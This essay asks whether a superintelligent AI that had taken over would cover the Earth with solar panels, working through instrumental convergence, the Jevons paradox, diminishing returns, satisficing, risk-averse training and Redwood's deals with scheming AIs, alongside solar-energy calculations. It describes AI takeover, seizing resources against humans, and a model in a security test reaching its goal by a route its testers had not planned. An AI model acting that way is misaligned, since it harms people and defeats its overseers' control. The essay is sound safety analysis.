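# Whether a superintelligent optimiser would cover the Earth with solar panels and food synthesisers

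## The claim, the objection and the energy figures behind both

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far outperforms humans at nearly every kind of thinking. Researchers who worry about building one often discuss a takeover, in which one or more AIs seize effectively all power from humans against their developers' intentions. One prediction is that an AI that took over would cover the land and sea with solar panels, data centres and factories. In one version, the factories include food synthesisers, which make edible calories from electricity, air, water and minerals without growing crops. People and forests die as a side effect of losing light and land to the panels and factories, not because the AI is hostile to them.

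Many people object that the plan is too wasteful for a superintelligence. Nearly all of the Sun's light misses the Earth and machines don't need air, so they see little reason for it to bother with the surface of one small planet. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber built a keynote address around this premise, saying that most resources lie outside "our thin film of biosphere", according to TelecomTV's *Moonshot*. A writer named Platt, in a prediction reproduced by Elon University, said robots would move some of their work to the asteroid belt in search of cheap energy and minerals. Bardi, in *The Limits to AIs*, an essay written with the chatbot Claude, expects humans and AIs to compete for land only for a while, after which the machines may leave most of the Earth to people. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX launches rockets, said in February 2026 that space would be the cheapest place to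 put AI within three years, as Fortune (2026) reported.

Some of these reasons for going to space would vanish after a takeover. The case for orbit in the Fortune article rests partly on solar panels working five times as well there as on the ground, and partly on scarce land and red tape on Earth. Platt's robots go to the asteroids partly because nobody there regulates pollution or noise. An AI that already controlled the planet would have no regulators to escape and could use any land it liked. The better sunlight and the minerals would still be reasons to go.

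Written out in steps, the objection runs like this:

1. A superintelligence picks the plan that best serves its goal.
2. Covering the Earth with panels is not that plan, because space offers far more energy.
3. So a superintelligence will not cover the Earth with panels.
4. So it will leave the Earth habitable.

Even if the first three steps are right, the fourth does not follow, because showing that one way of ruining a planet is inefficient does little to rule out the others. *Prediction*, an essay from an online forum on AI risk, starts from the inefficiency argument and still predicts the end of life on Earth. It argues that an AI that wanted to fill the universe with some worthless object would do badly to begin by converting the Earth into those objects, since nearly all the matter it could ever reach lies elsewhere. The AI would do better to become more intelligent first, which takes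 computers, so it would turn the Earth's surface into a computer, and life would die from lack of room or from the heat. A commenter objected that a planet is a poor shape for shedding heat and that computers would work better in solar orbit. The author granted that collectors around the Sun might be best in the long run, but thought the AI would use the Earth's surface first.

The second step also has a weakness. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence since the 2000s, attributes the objection to "e/accs", or effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) answers that having plenty of energy elsewhere is no reason for an AI to leave Earth's share. It would get slightly more by taking all the Sun's light than by leaving a gap for the Earth, and it has no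 motive to leave the gap unless it cares about something on Earth. People disagree about how small that sacrifice would be and whether anything could induce an AI to make it.

### Why an AI would seek resources at all

Both sides assume that an AI would want large amounts of energy and matter. The classic argument for this comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in a conference volume in 2008. Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. These include acquiring resources and using them efficiently.

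In the talk that accompanied the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) asked his audience to imagine a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Space, time, free energy and matter help with almost any goal, including chess, where more hardware allows a deeper search. Nothing in the robot's goal counts against hurting people to get that hardware. Omohundro also had a reason for expecting the robot to pursue its goal consistently. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, using up time and energy without ending up anywhere it likes better. A system that can rewrite itself has an incentive to remove such circular preferences. Once it has removed them all, it behaves like an optimiser, an agent that picks whichever available action it expects to advance its goal the most.

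Omohundro's later text, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), describes an agent with both drives. The agent tries to acquire resources quickly, because it can then use them for longer and keep rivals away from them, and it also tries to make "every joule of energy, every atom" count. Omohundro added that most resources are in space and concluded that the agent would explore space, but he did not conclude that it would stay off the Earth. An AI's efficiency therefore does not by itself protect the Earth, because an agent that wastes nothing may still try to acquire every resource it can.

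The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the argument more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some instrumental values, meaning things worth having as a means to something else, would raise an agent's chances of reaching its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations. Many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that many people have reason to fill out a tax return, but nobody has a drive to do it. When writers in this debate say that an AI "wants" something, they are likewise best read as saying that it has reason to pursue it.

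Bostrom also called it entirely unwarranted to hope that a superintelligence without rivals would settle for a modest amount of resources, perhaps enough computing power to run its own mind. More computers would let it think faster and for longer, more matter would give it backups and defences, and these projects could easily use up more than one planet. Even an agent that wanted only 32 paperclips might go on acquiring resources after making them, to check and recheck the count, so long as it had no better use for the resources and taking them had no relevant downside. Space gives an agent a further reason to expand, because once it can build one probe that copies itself, it can colonise much of the reachable universe without building another. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet would have reason to harvest everything else, if only to guard the planet better. Bostrom's claim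 that easily obtained resources in space would lead an AI to take more in total is different from the objection's claim that they would lead it to take less from the Earth.

He acknowledged that an agent without easy ways to expand may not find expansion worthwhile, and that the possible presence of other superintelligences complicates the reasoning in ways he did not claim to understand. He also warned that the thesis predicts which instrumental values an agent will pursue, "not the specific actions" it will take. The theory therefore gives the solar-panel scenario rather little support. It gives grounds to expect a search for energy, but none to expect panels rather than fusion reactors, or the Pacific rather than an orbit near Mercury. The same warning applies to confident predictions that the AI would leave Earth.

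*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) disputes the chess robot example, arguing that a program's goals have meaning only inside the search space its designers gave it. A chess program searches through chess moves, and robbing a bank is not a chess move. This is surely correct about ordinary chess programs, but it has less force against systems that act on real computers. Yudkowsky describes a 2024 security test of OpenAI's model o1 in which the server that the model was supposed to attack had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a control interface that the testers had left open by mistake, started a new copy of the server and had it print the answer. The episode shows a system reaching its goal by a route the test's designers had not planned, though it doesn't show the system seeking unlimited resources. A takeover AI would by definition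 have gone much further. The 2018 objection therefore concerns whether anyone will build such an AI, and has little bearing on what the AI would do with a planet.

The best-known short version of the resource argument comes from a book chapter by Yudkowsky (2008). He wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something ...". In the original passage, the AI can rearrange all the matter in the solar system, so Yudkowsky had already included the resources of space, though people often quote the line as if it were only about the Earth.

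### Who has pictured a covered Earth

Two prominent figures in the AI industry have spoken of an Earth covered in machinery, though neither was forecasting a hostile takeover. One was Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, in episode *#599* of the comedian Theo Von's podcast This Past Weekend (2025). When Von asked how big data centres need to be, Altman described visiting a building site in Abilene, Texas, for a data centre that would draw about one gigawatt. He then guessed "that a lot of the world gets covered in data centers over time", but immediately added that people might put them in space or build a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. A little later he said that tiling the Earth was how the short term looked to him, and left the long term open.

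In Altman's picture, people do the building because they want more computing power. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity as 'this weird emergent thing'*, remarked that neither man had addressed the possibility of AI pushing humans into a supporting role. Altman guessed that the building would cover a lot of the world, but the headline of The Daily Grail's *Future Slop* has him saying that it must cover all of it: "we're going to need to tile the entire Earth".

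Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and formerly its chief scientist, says on film that it is "pretty likely" that solar panels and data centres will cover the entire surface of the Earth. The remark appears in a short documentary that the Guardian released in November 2023, and that a forum user transcribed in *Ilya the AI scientist shaping the world*. The Guardian's description, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, dates the conversations to between 2016 and 2019, when the film-maker Tonje Hessen Schei was interviewing him for the documentary *iHuman*. Sutskever was therefore talking about AI in general, some years before ChatGPT existed.

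His version is darker than Altman's, though he describes no seizure of power. Earlier in the film he compares how autonomous AIs are likely to regard humans with how humans regard animals, saying that people are fond of animals but do not ask their permission before building a highway. Near the end he says that the future will be good for the AI regardless, and that it would be nice if it were good for humans too. Because the film is edited, the order of these remarks may be the film-maker's, though a viewer can easily join them into a single prediction that AIs will pave the planet over human objections.

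Altman, Sutskever and *Prediction* mention data centres, solar panels and computers, but not food. The version with food synthesisers is therefore a scenario to test, not a forecast from any of the three.

### Power, energy and four figures

Testing it requires calculations that distinguish energy from power. Physicists measure energy in joules and power, the rate at which energy flows, in watts. One watt is one joule per second. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so the Abilene data centre, at one gigawatt (10^9 watts), would draw as much power as ten million bodies.

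*But why would the AI kill us?* suggests that an indifferent AI would burn the living world as fuel, because the living matter on a square metre of land holds about ten times the energy that the same area receives from sunlight in a day. The author says the figure is from memory. Even if it is right, the fuel can be burned only once and would provide as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same ground. That might be useful to an AI in a great hurry, but it could not sustain a civilisation.

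Sunlight is a flow, and four figures describe the flows that matter.

| Flow | Power in watts | Compared with human use |
|---|---|---|
| Human energy use, all sources | about 2 × 10^13 | 1 |
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | about 1.7 × 10^17 | about 8,500 times |
| Total output of the Sun | about 3.8 × 10^26 | about 19 trillion times |

The fourth figure links the two solar rows. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, each square metre that directly faces the light receives 1,361 watts above the atmosphere. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc with an area of about 1.27 × 10^14 square metres, and multiplying by 1,361 gives 1.7 × 10^17 watts. The Sun's whole output passes through a sphere around it with a radius equal to the Earth's distance, about 150 million kilometres. That sphere has an area of about 2.8 × 10^23 square metres, and multiplying again by 1,361 gives 3.8 × 10^26 watts. The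 Earth receives a little less than one part in two billion of that output.

The objection is persuasive because the Sun's total output, in the last row of the table, is far larger than the share that reaches the Earth. But that share is still large compared with human energy use. The sunlight that reaches the Earth in about an hour carries as much energy as humanity uses in a year, and an AI that had just taken over would inherit an economy of human size. If that economy kept doubling its use of power, it would need thirteen doublings to match all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and another thirty-one to match the Sun's output.

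## What "efficient" means for an optimiser

People who say that a superintelligence would be too efficient to cover the Earth with solar panels may mean either resource efficiency or instrumental efficiency, but they usually want to conclude something different from both. Resource efficiency is how much of a wanted result someone gets from each unit of energy, matter or time. A hybrid taxi that burns only four litres of petrol per 100 kilometres is efficient in this sense. An agent is instrumentally efficient if it always does at least as well, by its own goals, as the best plan a human can think of for it. A chess app comes close to this against an ordinary player, who can't find a better move for the app than the one it makes.

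Restraint means using few resources in total. A pensioner who drives an old car only to the shops, 1,000 kilometres a year, burns 120 litres of petrol, even though the car uses twelve litres per 100 kilometres. A taxi that uses four litres per 100 kilometres burns 2,000 litres a year, because it covers 50,000 kilometres. If the taxi driver also chose every route and shift perfectly, the taxi would probably burn even more petrol, because it would carry more passengers.

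It is restraint that would protect the Earth, and a superintelligence could have both kinds of efficiency without any of it.

### What a better plan rules out

Instrumental efficiency is an idea from Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment, the problem of getting AIs to pursue the goals their developers intend. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent efficient relative to you, in some domain, if it never makes a real error there that you could systematically predict. This applies to beliefs as well as plans. A superintelligence might not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but you should not expect to know in advance that its estimate will be ten per cent too high. The AI could also use any reasoning that led you to that conclusion, and it would correct the estimate.

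The argument about plans uses the paperclip maximiser, the field's standard example of an AI whose only goal is to bring about as many paperclips as possible. Suppose someone predicts that it will follow plan X, but you think of plan Y, which would yield more paperclips. An efficient AI can think of any useful plan a human can, so it can think of Y too. You can therefore predict that it will not follow X. If it does, either Y had a flaw that you missed or X was better than it looked.

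Knowing that plan Y would produce more paperclips than plan X doesn't let you predict that the AI will follow Y. There may be a plan Z that beats both and that no human has thought of, and a superintelligence is the sort of agent that would find it. Arbital says this explicitly, though in conversation it recommends the blunt version, "No, it wouldn't do X, because Y would produce more paperclips."

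A companion page, Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents*, suggests a way to keep human feelings out of such predictions. It replaces the AI's mind with an imagined device that looks into the future that would follow each possible output, counts the paperclips there, and produces the output that leads to the most. This exaggerates what any real AI could do, since the device could crack any code at once. The metaphor is useful because nobody expects a time machine to be persuaded or to find a plan distasteful. When people call each other "wasteful", the word is partly a reproach, but applied to the device it can only mean that some other output leads to more paperclips.

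Collecting sunlight in space and leaving the Earth alone would yield vastly more energy than covering the Earth with solar panels and stopping there. The objection is therefore right that an efficient superintelligence will not stop at covering the Earth.

The objection leaves out a third plan, Z, which is to collect sunlight in space and use the Earth too. Z would yield slightly more energy than Y, as Yudkowsky pointed out in his reply to the e/accs. The reasoning that ruled out X for an efficient AI also rules out Y, unless using the Earth would take more resources than it yields or the AI has some reason to want the planet intact.

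Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the point with chimpanzees in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both species of chimpanzee are endangered, they write, although many people care about chimpanzees and hardly anybody hates them. Humans have plenty of land elsewhere, but they take the forest as well because they can have both.

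The comparison ranks plans only by how many paperclips they produce, so it also doesn't favour gentle plans over destructive ones. The plan that beats solar panels might be a fleet of fusion reactors that heats the oceans, or a mining operation that takes apart the Earth's crust.

The argument is also limited to the options an agent has at the time. Just after a takeover, an AI might own many factories but very few rockets. It could not yet build collectors around the Sun, and panels on the ground might be a step towards them. In that case, the panels would be part of the better plan, and their low final yield would not count against them.

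#### Whether a takeover AI would be efficient at all

According to Arbital, no instrumentally efficient agents are yet known outside very limited domains, such as perfect play at tic-tac-toe. Large and powerful organisations do not qualify. A company's share price often jumps when it sacks a bad chief executive, which means that many outsiders had seen the mistake for years before the company corrected it.

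One reader left a short proof on the page that a superintelligence must be efficient at everything. If it corrects any bias it knows about and is better than humans at every task, including predicting its own errors, then it can foresee any error that humans can foresee and will already have corrected it. The proof is valid, but it relies almost entirely on the assumption that the AI is better at every task. An AI could be far better than humans at most things and still have a few blind spots.

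Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments that efficiency is sufficient for many of the interesting consequences of superintelligence but necessary for almost none of them. He argued that the safety problem does not change in kind when a system becomes smarter than people in every way rather than in some ways, and he was content to start from an AI whose beliefs were only as accurate as an average college graduate's. The reply granted that efficiency is "often overpowered as an assumption" for the conclusion at hand, but defended it as a compact answer to anyone who predicts that a very capable AI will do something when a human can see a better way.

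Christiano was not writing about solar panels, but his point weakens the objection more than it weakens the case for fearing a takeover. An AI could be strong enough to take over despite plenty of bad habits, as companies succeed despite theirs, but the objectors need an AI that does not then use the planet badly. Still, the advantage of space is obvious, because the Sun is larger than the Earth. An AI could notice this without being efficient relative to all of humanity, so the objectors can probably rule out the crudest version of the panel plan with a much weaker assumption.

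### Why better use of energy need not mean less of it

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons pointed out that Britain had burned more coal as its steam engines improved. James Watt's engine did far more work per tonne of coal than earlier engines. That made steam power cheaper, so it spread to mills, mines and ironworks where it had not been worth the cost, and total coal consumption rose, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox.

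Greater efficiency does not always increase total energy use. The effect depends on whether people want much more of what the energy provides. Britain in 1865 wanted much more mechanical work. But a household that replaces its fridge with one that uses half the electricity does not usually buy a second, because it already has about as much refrigeration as it wants.

A paperclip maximiser is like Jevons's Britain and will never become like the household. Suppose it can put a solar panel in a sunny desert, where the panel will supply 1,000 units of energy over its life, or in a gloomy valley, where it will supply 200. Installing a panel takes up the time of robots that could otherwise have bent 300 paperclips by hand. At first, the AI's machines make one paperclip per unit of energy. The desert panel yields 1,000 paperclips, far more than the 300 the robots could have made, so the AI builds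 it. The valley panel would yield only 200, so the AI doesn't build it.

Then the AI invents a machine that makes two paperclips per unit of energy. A panel in the valley would now yield 400 paperclips, more than the 300 the AI gives up to build it, so the AI builds there too. Doubling its resource efficiency has raised its energy use from 1,000 units to 1,200, because the better machine made the valley worth covering with panels.

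If the goal is instead exactly 1,000 paperclips, the result reverses. The old machine needed 1,000 units of energy to make them, and the new one needs 500. Better machines therefore lower consumption for an agent whose goal has a ceiling. Anyone who argues that efficiency would lead an AI to restraint must also argue that its wants would run out, or at least fade.

### Diminishing returns

Human wants fade as they are met, which is the most natural reason to think an optimiser's would too. A second house adds less to most people's lives than the first, and a tenth adds less still. Vallstrom (2026), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, applies this idea to civilisations. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why humans see no sign of other civilisations when the galaxy seems to have had so much time and room for them. Vallstrom suggests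 that old civilisations and the AIs that succeed them stop expanding because more matter and energy would do them little good.

The paper uses a stricter definition of diminishing returns than economists do. Economists mean that each extra unit adds less than the one before, even if only slightly less. Vallstrom requires the benefit to grow more slowly than any root of the resource, including the hundredth root. Logarithmic benefit, where each doubling of resources adds the same amount, meets this requirement. Vallstrom cites research finding that people's life satisfaction depends on income in roughly this way, and that in many rich countries, using more resources no longer does much for well-being.

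All of that evidence is about people. An agent that simply counts paperclips would value the millionth as much as the first. Vallstrom's case also depends on evolution favouring cooperation among AIs as it does among animals, so that they would want a good reason before doing anything with a large impact. The evidence on whether wealth makes people kinder is mixed, even in the paper's own survey. In experiments where one person divides a sum and the other has no say, the divider gives away a smaller share as the sum gets bigger. The silence of the galaxy is evidence of restraint only if other intelligent beings exist there.

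A logarithm is about the most favourable returns curve anyone has measured. An agent with logarithmic returns would still be very ambitious, because it values each doubling of its power supply equally. The thirty-one doublings from the Earth's sunlight to the Sun's whole output are therefore worth more than twice as much to it as the thirteen that come before. Once it had the rest of the Sun's light, the Earth's share would add less than a billionth of one further doubling. A slight reason to leave the Earth's sunlight alone would outweigh that gain, but an agent with no such reason would take it.

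#### An AI that prefers $394 to half a chance at everything

Some returns diminish faster than a logarithm and have a ceiling. The philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), propose that companies deliberately train AIs to value resources in this way. Their running example is an AI whose utility, the quantity it tries to make as high as possible on average, depends on its wealth in dollars, w:

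u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

The AI's utility is 0 with no money, about 0.63 with $100, 0.9997 with $800, and no more than 1 with the entire universe.

Suppose this AI thinks that a rebellion would have a 50% chance of winning it the universe and a 50% chance of leaving it with nothing. Humans offer to pay it to cooperate instead, but it thinks there is only a 51% chance that they will keep their promise. Rebelling has an expected utility of 0.5. Accepting a payment of w has an expected utility of 0.51 × u(w), which exceeds 0.5 once the payment reaches about $394. An AI that valued resources linearly would want most of the universe in return for cooperating.

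This is the strongest result in favour of restraint, but it depends on risk, because the AI accepts the $394 only because rebellion might fail. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that the method would not restrain AIs powerful enough to be nearly certain of success. An AI that has already taken over is no longer gambling, and its utility still rises slightly with every dollar. Thornley and MacAskill also warn that diminishing utility determines which gambles an agent will accept, not how hard it will work for its next dollar. Rich people tend to work less because they dislike effort, and an AI need not share that dislike.

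In the forum discussion *Risk averse AIs*, a commenter argued that a strong risk-averse AI might take over because of its caution, so that humans could not interfere with what it had. A defender of the proposal replied that such an AI would care almost as much about softening a disaster as about preventing it, and that a dependable salary would soften it. The reply seems right as long as the AI thinks it is more likely to receive the salary than to succeed in taking over, so it again seems to apply only to AIs that could lose.

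The early evidence on whether anyone can train an AI to have such preferences is partly encouraging. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) uses first-person descriptions of an agent for whom money and computing power quickly lose their value. The researchers trained four open models, two Qwen and two Gemma, to behave as if the description were always in front of them. On the main test of choices between gambles, both Gemma models came close to matching copies of themselves that were given the description, while the Qwen models improved much less. When the question format changed, however, the best Qwen models trained this way beat every rival method. The larger Gemma model became too cautious when a gamble was nearly even, and all four models showed a stronger preference for immediate reward, which the researchers had not intended. The tests used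 questions about imaginary bank balances, and nobody can safely run an equivalent test with a real planet at stake.

### AIs that need nothing from anyone

Another hope is that AIs would have no reason to compete with living things because AIs don't eat them. Morris (2025), in *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*, observes that humans are heterotrophs, organisms that must consume other life for energy. Morris thinks this history inclines people towards zero-sum competition, and that they pass the habit on to AI when they design and train it. Morris expects an AI without this bias to tend towards negotiation and a stable balance with other intelligences. A reader could easily conclude from this that a self-sufficient AI would have no need to grab power.

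A tree makes its own food from light, air, water and minerals, but it still competes for light by growing over its neighbours, and the seedlings underneath die in the shade. An AI that ran on solar panels would be self-sufficient in the same sense, and it would need light too. Not having to eat other creatures would remove one motive for killing them, but competition for light, which is the motive that matters for the panel scenario, would remain.

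An AI's self-sufficiency may even remove a protection for humans. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models an AI that is stronger than humans, does not share their aims, and decides whether to trade with them or rob them. It takes some of what they make but not all. If humans can credibly threaten to produce only enough to live on, robbery is no longer worthwhile, and a patient AI does better by paying in advance for the goods it would otherwise have stolen. The AI in this model holds back because it wants things that humans produce. An AI with its own mines, factories and power plants could ignore the threat, because it would lose nothing if humans produced only enough for themselves.

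### Satisfied AIs and lazy AIs

An agent can fully meet a satiable goal with limited resources, after which more resources add nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares use oxygen as their example. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but people who have enough air do not spend their lives stockpiling canisters. An AI whose goals were all satiable might need only the output of a single power station.

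They reply that all of the goals would have to be like that. People also want wealth, or acclaim, or a better world, and a person with one limited want and one unlimited want has unlimited wants overall. Likewise, an AI with a thousand satisfied preferences and one unsatisfied preference can still use whatever resources the others leave over. An AI with more complicated goals is more likely to have such a preference. Suppose that each of an AI's goals has a 10% chance of being insatiable, independently of the others. With twenty goals, the chance that at least one is insatiable is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. The 10% is invented, and real goals would not be independent, but it is hard to dispute that the chance rises with the number of goals.

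Yudkowsky and Soares add that a goal may seem possible to satisfy fully when it isn't. An AI that wanted only to paint one particular car red could keep spending energy on becoming more certain that the car was red, and then on defences against anyone who might paint it blue. Bostrom's agent similarly keeps recounting its 32 paperclips to become more certain of the number. An AI that wanted to keep something safe until the end of time might want a galaxy's worth of fortifications in case of aliens.

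The argument from insatiable wants assumes that every preference gives an AI a reason to use more resources. An AI might also prefer not to disturb things, as many people do with old forests, which would give it a reason to use less. The argument doesn't establish which preference would prevail, but it does show that a modest main goal is not enough to limit an AI's use of resources.

Suppose, though, that the AI really can be satisfied. Yudkowsky and Soares still expect people to die, for reasons that have little to do with appetite:

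- "Satisfied" might mean satisfied with a whole solar system, and this is the nearest one.
- Humans who built one superintelligence could build another, which might compete with the first, so a contented AI has a motive to stop them.
- The AI's work begins on Earth. Even if it could meet its goals without harming anyone, the most direct route may run through the planet's resources, and an AI that does not care about people has no reason to take a detour.

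The point about rivals is open to doubt, because an AI that had seized effectively all power could presumably leave the planet habitable and still stop humans from building computers.

#### Good enough, and no more

A related idea is to build an AI that satisfices, which means it accepts any plan that is good enough instead of searching for the best. A satisficer asked for a 99% chance of at least 32 paperclips may order a box of them and stop.

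A satisficing AI that needs at least a 99% chance of 32 paperclips may get a box of them, but it may also convert the Earth's crust into factories. Both plans meet the threshold, and satisficing doesn't rule out a plan for far exceeding it. The AI needs some further reason to prefer the box, such as a dislike of effort.

*Can we just make it lazy?*, also from the online supplement, argues that a dislike of effort isn't safe either. A very lazy person who could easily create a hard-working servant would do so and hand over all the work. A lazy superintelligence could likewise build a more energetic AI, or rewrite itself to be less lazy, if that took the least effort. The harder-working AI would then do to the Earth whatever served its own goals.

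The argument holds if the lazy AI counts only its own effort, because delegating takes almost none. But delegation saves no effort if the AI counts everything its actions set off, including the effort of any AI it builds. In a longer discussion, *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a disposition of this second kind, in which an AI pushes on the world a little, but not too much, and doesn't build anything that pushes harder. They doubt that training would produce this disposition in an AI that was also capable enough to cure cancer. Training might yield an AI that talks like a lazy person and behaves like one for a while, but they expect the laziness to wear off as the AI grows and modifies itself. They also expect companies not to try to build such an AI, because lazy products sell badly.

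Their main support is a general lesson they draw from past research, that "push on reality in this direction" is a simpler and more stable structure for planning than any version that limits the pushing. They cite no experiment for it, and no superintelligence exists to test it on. They have shown that ordinary laziness would be an unreliable safeguard, but they haven't ruled out a safe form of it.

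#### Paying AIs in things they want cheaply

In 2026, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposed that developers put satiable goals to use. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* starts from the fact that training can leave an AI with wants that nobody intended. Some of these would take very few resources to grant, and the leading candidate is a wish for high scores from its graders. The essay compares these wants to hunger. Hunger isn't a noble motive, but it is compatible with being a good person, and most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat. Sensible societies therefore let people earn their food honestly. Similarly, a developer who refuses an AI something trivial may needlessly turn it against them.

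The developers work out how much to pay the AI by offering it a choice between two options. One is a guaranteed payment, perhaps with a small bonus for good work. The other is, say, a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most, and otherwise some neutral outcome. The developers adjust the guaranteed payment until the AI is roughly indifferent, then pay it that much for every task as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. If all its unintended wants are cheap, it should not attempt a takeover unless its chance of success exceeds 0.99 multiplied by its confidence that the developers will keep paying. For an AI that was 90% confident of being paid, that threshold would be about 89%.

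The essay describes an informal version of this test on Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic. The model could choose between a donation to a charity of its choice and a chance at some other cheap reward. In one of two trials it reluctantly picked the donation, and in the other it would not choose. It generally denied having any hidden preferences, but this is weak evidence either way, since an AI with embarrassing preferences might deny them too.

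Even a successful version could go wrong if the AI also had ambitious wants. The essay describes a hypothetical AI whose motives are 90% cheap to satisfy and 10% ambitious. Once the developers had met the cheap wants, the AI would focus entirely on the ambitious ones, though it would still fear losing its payments. Redwood Research also says that satiation is "not an indefinitely scalable solution", and that AIs vastly more powerful than humanity might take control even if their unintended wants were cheap. A companion proposal, Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, covers only AIs with no more than about a 1% chance of taking over.

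The proposal gives a decent reason to think that some AIs could be satisfied with little, and that people could live alongside those AIs by giving them what they want. It gives much less reason to expect restraint from a superintelligence that nobody is in a position to supply. The arrangement works because developers can withhold something the AI wants, and a takeover would end their ability to do so. An AI that wanted only a high score could seize the computer that awards the scores, and how much of the Earth it then used would depend on how thoroughly it wanted to guard that computer.

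## How much energy solar panels could collect on Earth

An AI that covered the whole Earth with today's solar panels would turn about a ninth of the arriving sunlight into electricity. Clouds and air stop nearly half of the light before it reaches the ground, and the panels turn most of the rest into heat.

### From the top of the atmosphere to the ground

Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers the full 1,361 watts per square metre only where the Sun is directly overhead. It arrives at an angle elsewhere on the day side, and half of the Earth is in darkness. The Earth's surface has four times the area of the disc that faces the Sun, so the average over the whole surface, day and night, is 1,361 ÷ 4, or about 340 watts per square metre, before any losses in the atmosphere.

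Clouds, air and dust reflect about 75 of those watts back to space. The atmosphere absorbs about 80 more, much of it in water vapour. That leaves an average of about 185 watts per square metre at the surface, almost the same over land and sea. Ground and water normally reflect about 25 of the 185, which brings the Earth's albedo, the share of sunlight it reflects, to about 0.3. Panels are darker than most ground, so they would absorb some of that reflected light, which would warm the planet.

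Unlike the 185-watt figure, manufacturers' power ratings for panels don't allow for night and bad weather. They assume 1,000 watts of sunlight per square metre, roughly what a panel gets at noon under a clear sky. According to Fraunhofer ISE's *Photovoltaics Report* (2025), an annual survey by a German solar research institute, the world had panels rated at a total of 2,156 gigawatts at the end of 2024. They generated 2,112 terawatt-hours that year, an average of about 240 gigawatts. The average was lower than the rating partly because installers added more than a quarter of the panels during the year, but mostly because of night, cloud and low sun.

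### What a panel turns into electricity

A panel's efficiency is the share of incoming sunlight it turns into electricity. Fraunhofer ISE found that the average silicon panel sold by the largest manufacturers in 2024 had an efficiency of 22.7%. A working system delivers 80% to 90% of its rated output because of losses such as heat, dirt and wiring. This brings its overall efficiency to between 18% and 20%, so 20% is a fair assumption for a planet covered with ordinary equipment.

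Better panels already exist. The July 2026 edition of the same survey, Philipps and Warmuth's *Photovoltaics Report*, puts the efficiency of commercial silicon panels at just under 25%, up from about 17% a decade earlier. According to pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026), the record is 26.4% for a large silicon panel and 28.1% for a single large silicon cell, one of the wafers inside a panel. Silicon has little room left to improve. *Characterization and optimization of high-efficiency crystalline silicon solar cells* (2024) estimated a practical ceiling of 27.79%. The 28.1% cell exceeded that estimate, but its edges were masked during the test. Another cell, measured whole, reached 27.8%.

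The ceiling exists because sunlight contains photons, or particles of light, with different energies. A photon needs a minimum energy, called the band gap, to free an electron in a given material. A silicon cell can't use photons below this minimum, which carry about 19% of the energy in sunlight. A photon above the minimum still frees only one electron, and its surplus energy becomes heat, so the cell loses about another 33%. It loses more when freed electrons fall back into place. William Shockley and Hans-Joachim Queisser calculated in 1961 that these effects limit the efficiency of any cell with a single light-absorbing layer to about 30%. Later calculations, using the measured spectrum of sunlight, raised the limit to about 33%, though silicon's own limit is closer to 29%.

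A cell with several layers wastes less energy. The top layer absorbs blue light, whose photons carry the most energy, and lets the rest through to layers with smaller band gaps. *High-Efficiency, Multijunction Solar Cells for Large-Scale Solar Electricity Generation* (Kurtz, 2006) gives the limit for infinitely many layers as 68%, or about 87% if mirrors or lenses concentrate the light. The first few layers provide most of the gain. In *Transition Metal Dichalcogenides Multijunction Solar Cells Toward the Multicolor Limit*, Lee (2026) calculated that under the strongest possible concentration, one layer could reach about 40%, five layers 70.7% and fifty layers 84.5%. With only the band gaps available in one promising family of materials, five layers reached 61.5% and fifty only 63.4%.

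Concentrating sunlight would help little on a planet covered with solar panels. Lenses and mirrors can't focus light that clouds have scattered, and they don't increase the total sunlight the area receives. The relevant efficiency limit is therefore 68%, the limit without concentration.

Actual two-layer cells have just passed the single-layer limit. In July 2026 the Chinese manufacturer LONGi announced a silicon cell topped with a layer of perovskite, a cheap crystalline material, and a European test laboratory certified its efficiency at 35.5% (Ojha, 2026, *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell*). The best full-size panel of this type had reached only 29.4%, according to pv magazine.

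### Covering everything

The Earth's surface has an area of 5.1 × 10^14 square metres. At 185 watts per square metre and 20% efficiency, panels covering all of it would yield

5.1 × 10^14 × 185 × 0.20 ≈ 1.9 × 10^16 watts,

or about 950 times present human energy use. Land makes up 1.49 × 10^14 square metres of the total. Covering only the land would yield about 5.5 × 10^15 watts, or 275 times human use.

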